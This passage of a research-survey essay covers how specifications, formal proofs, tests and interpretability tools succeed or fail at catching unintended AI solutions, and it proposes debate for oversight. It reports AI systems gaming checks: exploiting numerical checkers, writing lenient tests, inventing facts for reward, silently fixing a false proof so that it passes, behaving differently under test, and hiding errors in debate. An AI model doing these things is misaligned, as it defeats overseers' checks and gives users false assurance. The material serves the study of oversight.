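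*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have had to fix 291 misstatements. In at least 83% of these, the ordinary wording was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translating it into Lean. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four could not be proved, and three claimed less than their authors intended.

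Only the last three could make a system look more successful than it was. However, as *OEIS Open* (2026) points out, misstated problems are probably easier to solve, so they may be overrepresented among the successes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 open problems are misstated, and a system solves 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. It will solve 20 misstated problems and about 48 correct ones, so nearly 30% of its apparent discoveries will be spurious.

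According to *Formal Conjectures*, when people examine the proofs and disproofs that automated systems find across the collection, they mostly discover misstatements. More carefully selected results can contain fewer. *OEIS Open* notes that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found none misstated.

Two of Erdős's problems show how much can depend on the wording:

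- For problem 124, the Lean statement contained an extra assumption that nobody had intended. The AI system Aristotle proved it in 2025 without using the assumption, so the result survived.
- For problem 728, the published wording was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Aristotle proved one version in January 2026, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. He died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. The problem now counts as fully resolved.

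A solver that is allowed to edit the surrounding file can also change a statement's meaning without changing its words, by redefining something the statement relies on. Evaluators therefore use extra tools, such as SafeVerify and Comparator, to check that a proof establishes the original claim.

Numerical checkers are easier to exploit than Lean. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is 0 at each of those points, although it is negative everywhere between them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, exploited this kind of loophole in checkers that tested a condition at separate points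 instead of over the whole range.

### A certificate for a different argument

Even when the statement is right, people may misunderstand what the Lean proof certifies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This settles two of the four alternatives in the official description of a prize problem. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. It took the Lean statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes, rather than writing its own.

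In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the paper. One step in the paper bounds the size of one function in terms of another, using four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The closest step in Lean needs five more, so it proves something weaker. Another step, which limits the effect of pressure, has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument.

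They also showed how such a mismatch can hide an error. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

which relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to put the argument into Lean, Astra silently used the correct one, and the code passed. A user who saw only that it had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

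The same thing has happened in research. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that its authors noticed a gap in ChatGPT's written proof only after Aristotle had completed a Lean version. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had repaired the gap.

This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean never checked that step. Someone who only wants to know if the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

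Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Much of the difficulty in translation comes from resolving ambiguities in ordinary language. The result means that no automatic check can replace the reader in every case. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a method that always works, so it does not prevent a person from translating a particular theorem correctly.

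OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

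The warning was justified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more.

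A Lean proof would have caught the wrong sign, but it could not have shown whether people wanted the theorem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If a model did choose the question, there was no earlier human intent to compare the statement with.

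### Software tests

Software is less favourable, because a test checks only some of what a program should do. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tests, but most wrongly rejected correct solutions rather than accepting unintended ones. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, even though software developers had screened all 500 problems for fair tests before the benchmark's release. The faults that OpenAI reported in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, also mostly caused correct solutions to be rejected.

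The audit of SWE-bench Verified does not show that tests rarely accept bad work, because it examined problems that models kept failing. Those problems were likely to reveal tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would more often appear among the problems that models pass. To find them, an auditor would have to read successful solutions and recognise what is wrong with them.

Tests that reject correct work can also encourage unintended solutions if developers use them for training. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name that the task description never mentions. A model would get no reward for a correct program written from the description alone, but would get full reward if it also copied the name from the test file. Training would then reinforce reading the tests, even though the test never accepted a faulty program.

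### Totals that hide their parts

A score that adds up several measures can fail even if each measure is accurate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures. They rewarded it for the number of facts, the proportion of facts that were true and overall quality, which another language model judged. The model learned to invent facts because the gain in detail outweighed the loss in correctness.

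Suppose a score adds 0.1 for each fact, up to 1 for the share of facts that are true, and up to 1 for quality. These weights are invented.

| Biography | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 facts, all true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 facts, 12 of them true | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The total rises by half, although 18 of the 30 claims are now false. A designer who watched only the total would think the model was improving. Wong and colleagues use the sum of the three scores as their performance measure for this task, but also track the inventions separately.

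The flaw is easy to see once somebody separates the score into its parts. The weights let gains on other parts outweigh a loss of accuracy, so false answers can earn a higher score. Many designers would fix this by giving no reward below a certain level of accuracy, but they would still have to know that accuracy needed protecting. If nobody had thought to measure it, the score would have risen in the same way and the table would have shown no decline.

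### Finding the gap before training does

Besides rereading a specification, validators can search for behaviour that scores well under it but that people reject. Each example exposes a gap. *Formal Conjectures* does this by running AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on new submissions. If AlphaProof quickly proves a supposedly hard problem, or disproves an easy special case, a person checks the wording. The collection also contains 2,144 test statements, which check that new definitions behave as expected.

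For a reward function, the equivalent is a trial run in which designers train an agent and watch what it does when its score is highest. This would have revealed the flipped Lego block. But a short trial can be misleading, because reward hacking sometimes appears suddenly. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the training reward and the true reward rose together before the true reward collapsed. A trial also reveals only faults that observers can recognise. An automated search has a similar limit if people must first list the faults to look for. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), for example, asks a language model to check a statement for one category of error at a time.

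Designers can also keep one measure of success out of training. The bridge engineers could drill into the steel of a few dozen bridges, which would be too expensive to do for every training example, and compare the results with the model's predictions. A sharp disagreement would show that past repairs were a poor stand-in for damage. This works best when the held-back measure is closer to what the designers intended and does not share the specification's flaws. If designers keep adjusting the model until it does well on that measure, the measure in effect becomes part of the specification.

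Even a good measure can become unreliable once training starts. In the biography experiment, Wong and colleagues used a probe to detect invented facts. The probe caught 68% of the fabrications in the data it was trained on, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the biography model learned to cheat. Using a stronger language model as the judge, with a lower threshold for flagging, suppressed the cheating completely.

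Another method is to have someone restate the specification independently and compare the versions. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-5.6 Sol translate a paper into Lean. The attempt soon exposed gaps in the argument that several AI reviews had missed. Lean had accepted every step, so only a comparison with the manuscript, made nine days into the work, could reveal that the Lean version still relied on assumptions the paper did not make.

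Mathematicians can reduce this risk by reusing a statement that others have already examined. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) takes its definition of a powerful number, in which every prime factor appears at least twice, unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*. The definition also counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which is odd but harmless here. The conjecture is about three consecutive powerful numbers, and a run starting at 0 or 1 would have to include 2, which is not powerful.

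*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of finished Lean proofs. One tool checks that each proof establishes its formal claim, and a language model separately helps to compare that claim with its description in ordinary words. Experts still judge whether the result matters.

### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something more ambitious, which is to extend this kind of proof from theorems to the effects of AI on the world. The proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to supply a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

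A proof that a system meets its specification would spare people from having to understand how the system works. In the imaginary SmartVault, the specification could require the diamond itself to stay on its pedestal, whatever the camera shows. A plan to replace the diamond with a fake could not be proved to meet that specification, even if nobody could follow the plan. But the world model would have to represent the diamond and every way of moving it, including ways that rely on physics nobody knows.

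Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the situations that matter most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that researchers lack the detailed models and measurements needed to extend its guarantee to the physical world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives an impossibility result for flawed world models, similar to the one Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards, but finds no equivalent of their reassuring result for finite lists of policies.

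Defenders can reply that a cautious model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof must then hold for all of them. This reply is convincing for a narrow machine whose behaviour engineers already know how to bound. For a system that acts among people, a range wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action, and a narrower one might leave out the outcome that matters.

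Someone also has to validate the safety specification. That person must notice that a condition is missing, describe it precisely enough to add, and judge whether the designers would want it. These are the same three steps the inspector takes with a model. People may find them easier here, because a specification is usually shorter than a model and uses their own concepts. They can also ask about consequences, as the SmartVault's overseers would, but they can't ask about a consequence that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

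Refrigerator makers faced this problem around 1930, when they wanted a coolant that was stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. Chlorofluorocarbons met those requirements. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The makers would presumably have rejected this effect if they had understood it, but a reviewer in 1930 could have compared the requirements with the makers' wishes and found nothing missing.

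## Predicting what a model will do

Molina and Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Inspectors can also use prediction, by checking whether what they have learned about a model helps them predict what it will do next, rather than whether its method makes sense to them.

By this test, an explanation is good to the extent that it improves forecasts of the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to produce it, whether or not anyone finds the mechanism natural. The bridge engineers could apply the thousands of terms they have on paper to new recordings. If the results matched the model's ratings, the pattern would pass, even though no engineer could say what it means. The test needs some limit on the forecaster's resources, because a second copy of the model would predict every answer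 perfectly without explaining anything.

### Actions and outcomes

Predicting a model's actions is different from predicting whether the results will be acceptable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that predictability should be a central goal of AI research, is mainly about results. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety. Someone who knew AlphaGo's strength could have predicted that it would beat most professionals, but not that it would play Move 37. Predicting results suits solutions that people cannot follow, since people often want a model for outputs they could not have produced themselves.

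The paper measures unpredictability by how badly the best available forecaster does:

unpredictability = min over p̂ in F of the average of S(p̂, v).

F is the set of forecasters that someone could build within a given budget, and p̂ is the probability a forecaster gives to each outcome. v is the outcome that occurs, and S is a penalty for being wrong, such as the squared error. The budget matters because some behaviour looks random until someone tries a more powerful forecaster.

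The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all do well 62.5% of the time. If each trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the average and gives every trip a 62.5% chance of success has an average squared error of 0.234. For a car that fails only on very winding roads, a forecaster who looks at the route first can bring the error close to 0. The paper ranks that car above an equally good one whose failures follow no visible pattern, because its owner can keep it off winding roads. The conditions in which a system reliably does well are called its validity envelope. Predictability alone is not enough, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable.

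### Ten cases and a hidden rule

If examining a model's internals yields real understanding, it should improve predictions of the model's actions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this on 720 small language models, each with a different hidden rule. They wanted to avoid a confusion in earlier auditing games, where a tool could appear to work because the auditor would have learned the same thing by asking the model. They therefore controlled what each model would reveal about itself:

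1. They wrote three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request breaks a policy. Each case has ten named fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower.
2. For each model, they drew a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A tree might answer yes only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.
3. They trained a version of Google's Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, on 100,000 cases until it followed the tree at least 95% of the time.
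4. They trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, and a third to give a confident explanation based on fields that the rule does not use. The remaining third received no training in explanation.
5. An auditor, itself a language model, saw ten cases with the model's answers and wrote down a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict the answers to 90 other cases.

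Some auditors also received the model's own explanation, obtained by writing "yes, because" or "no, because" after its answer and letting it continue. Others received the output of one internal tool on the same ten cases. Gradient attribution measures how much a small change to each word's internal representation would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. Circuit tracing follows the influence of features from one layer to the next.

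The table gives the percentage of new answers that the auditors predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had besides ten cases | Model not trained to explain | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
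| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were truthful, no internal tool did better than asking the model. When they were misleading or absent, the two gradient-based tools added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and the others gave no reliable benefit. Each average has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

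The gradient-based tools helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting answers. On models not trained in explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But an auditor who knows that price matters still has to find the price at which the answer changes, and ten cases may not be enough. When the rules used four fields, every auditor in the table predicted only 57% to 61% of the answers.

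Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores reflected. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens scores mostly reflected the content of the model's input, regardless of how the model used it. An AI agent spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

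The auditors had several advantages with these models. Every rule used fields with ordinary names, and every auditor knew which ten fields could matter. An auditor of the bridge model would have no such list. The models were also small, and a larger one might store its rules differently. Still, tools that barely help with a rule about price and colour are unlikely to do much better with a rule whose parts have no names.

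### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can contribute. Let D be the cases the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible forecaster with the given information. Then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit here is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If a tool provides 0.005 nats, the most it can add is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Doubling that limit to 10 points takes four times as much information, 0.02 nats.

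An interpretability tool can add nothing if a truthful explanation already settles the answer. Auditing a model whose output readily reveals its unintended behaviour is therefore a poor test of interpretability.

The limit is only a maximum. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of a yes, and a tool changes this to 95% in some cases and 85% in others. The tool has provided information, but the forecaster still guesses yes every time and is right no more often. Real auditors may also fail to use what a tool provides, like the AuditBench agent that ignored a relevant feature. W need not be understandable to people, so an unreadable list of numbers counts if some forecaster can use it. But Y is the model's answer, and the formula does not measure whether that answer is good.

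### Behaviour that nobody planted

The rules in *Pando* were planted, like the faults in most auditing games. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked whether internal tools help to predict behaviour that arises by itself. Their method collects the behaviour from ordinary use and finds its causes by experiment:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
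2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The input names had apparently misled the model, because it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers when the investigator renamed them a and b and changed nothing else.

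Each experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour, which gives forecasters a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Each forecaster read the original conversation and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the answer was yes. Some forecasters could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 questions about Gemma 3. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

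| Forecaster | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any forecaster, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Several of the researchers had helped develop these tools, and they tried hard to get a better result, including by running an AI agent overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

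The main problem seems to be that the tools describe what a model represents but not what causes its behaviour. In questions where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time. Indirect clues were more common, but they mostly repeated what the forecaster could already read in the conversation.

Some descriptions were misleading. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the forecaster concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the forecaster had leaned towards the right answer.

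Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because training for a narrow fault adds something to the activations that does not belong in the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which the tools show alongside everything else. This weakens the case for relying on success in auditing games, but it does not rule out tools that examine weights or circuits, which the study did not test. The study also did not let forecasters alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment itself.

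They also re-examined the examples Anthropic had published of using natural language autoencoders to find the causes of a model's behaviour, such as the faulty translations that led to the answers in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Opus 4.1 named the cause of the Russian answers in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The autoencoder had led Anthropic's researchers to the right data, but the older models could guess the explanation without it.

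A model may have no advantage over an outsider in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of these questions about themselves, and both came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy on new ones. But a different model trained on the same questions about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Qwen had apparently learned facts about its behaviour that any model could learn, and there was no sign that it was consulting its own internal state. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to elicit latent knowledge by asking a model about itself.

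The study provides limited evidence about unrecognisable solutions because the researchers kept only questions where the behaviour had a concrete cause that someone could state. They dropped cases such as a story character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, because they did not expect anyone to predict these from anything that can currently be put into words. The tools did not help on the unfiltered questions either, but even those covered only behaviour that a language model had noticed and summarised in a sentence.

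### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

Forecasters must also account for behaviour that never appears in testing but will appear in use, because a popular model answers far more questions than any auditor can ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) approaches this problem using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show the behaviour in response. An auditor can often estimate this probability even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, and the probability of a particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

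The forecast then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the sample. Take an invented test of 1,000 queries:

| Elicitation probability above | Queries in the test | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

If the model answered each query once, the auditor would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But in the table, queries with ten times the elicitation probability are ten times as rare. If this pattern continues, one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, and the auditor should expect about one in a million user queries to have at least a 10% chance of producing the behaviour.

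The extrapolation assumes that the sample is already in the extreme tail, where a regular pattern can be expected to hold, and that future queries will resemble past ones. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a phrasing that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing that phrasing, and the rest of the table would show no sign of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests updating the forecast during deployment, when developers can see users' actual queries.

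Auditors can also use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a rare answer. They draw answers from a different source, Q, that gives the rare answer more often, and weight each one by P(x)/Q(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under Q. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, while a version without safety training gives it half the time. In 1,000 samples from the second model, about 500 contain the answer, and each gets a weight of 0.00002. The average is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the real model's rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an unsafe model as Q, and reports that for some queries harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more ordinary samples.

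Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event.

Internal access lets an auditor estimate the probability of something the model has never been seen to do. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small language models, where the rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe one of the methods, which records the activations for ordinary inputs and splits each one into the part that favours the target token and the part that does not. It then combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand recorded activations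 give a million combinations. Some of these may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently, and they may not. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate rare events. Wu and Hilton found that it did worse than importance sampling over inputs, which searches for text that triggers the token, but that both beat ordinary random sampling. For the rarest tokens, though, the search often finds no triggering text and so gives an estimate of zero.

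Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that moves towards the event in stages. It finds activations that come somewhat closer to producing the token, generates more like them and repeats the process. If one activation in ten passes each stage, eight stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The staged method was more accurate than recombining activations in one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate in a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates, recombining could still score better, because it tends to overestimate.

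These methods require an auditor to specify an unintended solution, though not to have seen it. For example, an auditor can estimate how often a model will produce a token it has never produced, but has to say which token. Wu and Hilton require a property that each output either has or lacks. "Contains this word" qualifies, but "relies on a method we would reject" qualifies only if someone can decide which outputs it covers.

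### Forecasting reward hacking before training

A forecast could also prevent developers from creating an unintended solution. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

Their models learned to solve programming problems in two settings with known loopholes. In the first, the model could define the function that tested its solution, so it could write a test that any program would pass. In the second, it could earn full reward by memorising the examples shown in the problem. The researchers used a hidden set of proper tests to classify every attempt as correct, a hack or something else. In the first setting they also checked the model's test, and if it was wrong or too lenient, they counted the attempt as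 a hack even when the solution was correct.

Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected when it came. If a model hacks in 2% of its attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one hack for training to reinforce is 28% with 16 attempts and 73% with 64.

SimHack does not simulate the network itself. For each problem it keeps only three probabilities, one for each class of attempt, and updates them as follows:

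1. It draws a batch of attempts, Bₜ, from the current probabilities, Sₜ.
2. It calculates the next probabilities from Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ)·Sₜ + β(Bₜ), where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. A hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely.
3. It repeats this to the end of the planned training run, then runs the whole simulation again many times to get a range of possible onsets.

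The researchers fitted α and β to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast the median onset for eight training plans on a 4-billion-parameter model, and ran each plan ten times to check. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the plans was 0.85. Using five real runs of a plan to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One plan contributed zero error to both averages, possibly because hacking never took over in its runs. Without that plan, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

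Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one of the standard orders put the problems most prone to hacking first. Still, the forecasts were good enough to act on, and using them didn't require understanding what was changing inside the network.

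However, SimHack predicts only hacking that somebody can detect. It learns from attempts that the researchers have already classified, and the new training plan must use the same pool of problems. If a model found a new kind of hack that passed the hidden tests and the researchers' other checks, the researchers would classify it as correct. SimHack would then forecast the hack's spread as an improvement in the model's performance.

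### Who decides whether a forecast came true?

This problem affects every forecast of whether results will be acceptable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* states that such forecasters need training data in which somebody has rated how good each result was. Suppose 10% of a model's results are bad, but reviewers recognise only one bad result in a hundred. A forecaster trained on their ratings learns to predict what the reviewers will say, so it will predict a failure rate of 0.1%. The forecast will look accurate when the same reviewers check it.

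A forecast of what a model will do can be checked against the answer the model gives. But even a correct forecast does not show whether that answer was good.

One reply is that some outcomes eventually become obvious to everyone, as when a bridge cracks, and people can check today's forecasts against them then. This method is sound but slow, and for chlorofluorocarbons it would have meant waiting until the ozone layer was damaged.

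A failed prediction can also show people where to look without anyone judging the output. If an explanation has predicted 98% of the bridge model's ratings and then fails on every bridge in one county, the engineers have a reason to examine those ratings. If two forecasters disagree about a new case, that is also a reason to examine it, even before anyone knows who is right.

The best reply comes from the experiments with edited prompts. People can often judge the cause of an answer more easily than the answer itself. The engineers could ask for a forecast of whether the model's rating would change if a different crew recorded the same bridge on the same day. If it would, they could reject the model without understanding its method or learning anything new about metal fatigue.

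Someone still has to think of the crew as a possible cause. An AI investigator can try many more edits than a person can, but only edits it can describe, and some causes may have no description that anyone would think of. An edit may also reveal a cause that people don't know how to judge. If an engineer filtered out one faint frequency and the rating changed, they would still have to work out whether that frequency comes from the steel.

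### Outside the tested range

A forecast of a model's behaviour can hold in every test and still fail later. A prediction that the network trained on stars and moons would classify by shape would have been correct on every picture until someone moved the shapes. For years, people could safely predict that KataGo would beat human amateurs, until players learned to beat it by building rings of stones. A forecast could fail in the same way if a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently during tests.

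One response is to test forecasts on cases unlike those used to make them. SimHack's forecasts worked for a model nearly seven times as large as the one it learned from. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the models' predictions also improved on conversations from a different source, in which an AI auditor put them in difficult situations. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose how the test cases differed, and cases in the real world may differ in other ways.

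Operators can also refuse to use a model outside its validity envelope. This works well for a car that should avoid fog. It is harder when nobody has measured the important difference, because the operator cannot tell that the model has left the envelope. An alarm on the model's activations, like the one Mallen and colleagues built, might detect some unfamiliar cases even when nobody has identified what is unfamiliar about them.

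Knowing a model's mechanism helps most in predicting what it will do. The explanations that a network uses shape and that it uses position predict the same answers on all the original pictures, so no number of tests on such pictures could distinguish them. An inspector who found from the weights that the network uses position would know which prediction to trust when the shapes move. Similarly, the trigonometric formula for the network that adds predicts its answers to pairs nobody has tried, and a proof from the weights can guarantee those predictions. Nobody has such a complete account of how a large language model works, and predictions about what these models will do in new situations still rest mainly on how they behaved in earlier ones.

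## Widening what overseers can judge, or keeping models within it

Even if developers could forecast a model's behaviour perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether that behaviour was acceptable. If the model's strategies lie beyond what experts understand, developers can expand what experts are able to judge, or train the model so that it has no reason to use such strategies. Scalable oversight attempts the first, and one of its main proposals is debate between AI systems. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, attempts the second.

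### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model answers a question, another looks for flaws in the answer, and a person decides who wins. Developers then train both models on the verdict. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a software change too large for a person to review properly:

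1. The first model submits the code.
2. The second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
4. The second picks out one step, which calls a software library, and says the library behaves differently.
5. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version doesn't match it.
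6. The judge looks up the installed version.

The judge can settle this dispute without understanding the rest of the code. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power could decide much harder problems this way, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

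If debate works, the strong reading of the sceptic's fourth premise is false, because the judge only needs to know enough to answer the last small question. Debate would also raise s, the share of bad outputs that reviewers recognise, so a clean test record would put a tighter limit on the failure rate.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can defeat this process by hiding an error where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

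Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false, but the honest one cannot tell which interval to challenge. Whichever it picks, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten more. If only one interval in each round contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of following the error through six rounds.

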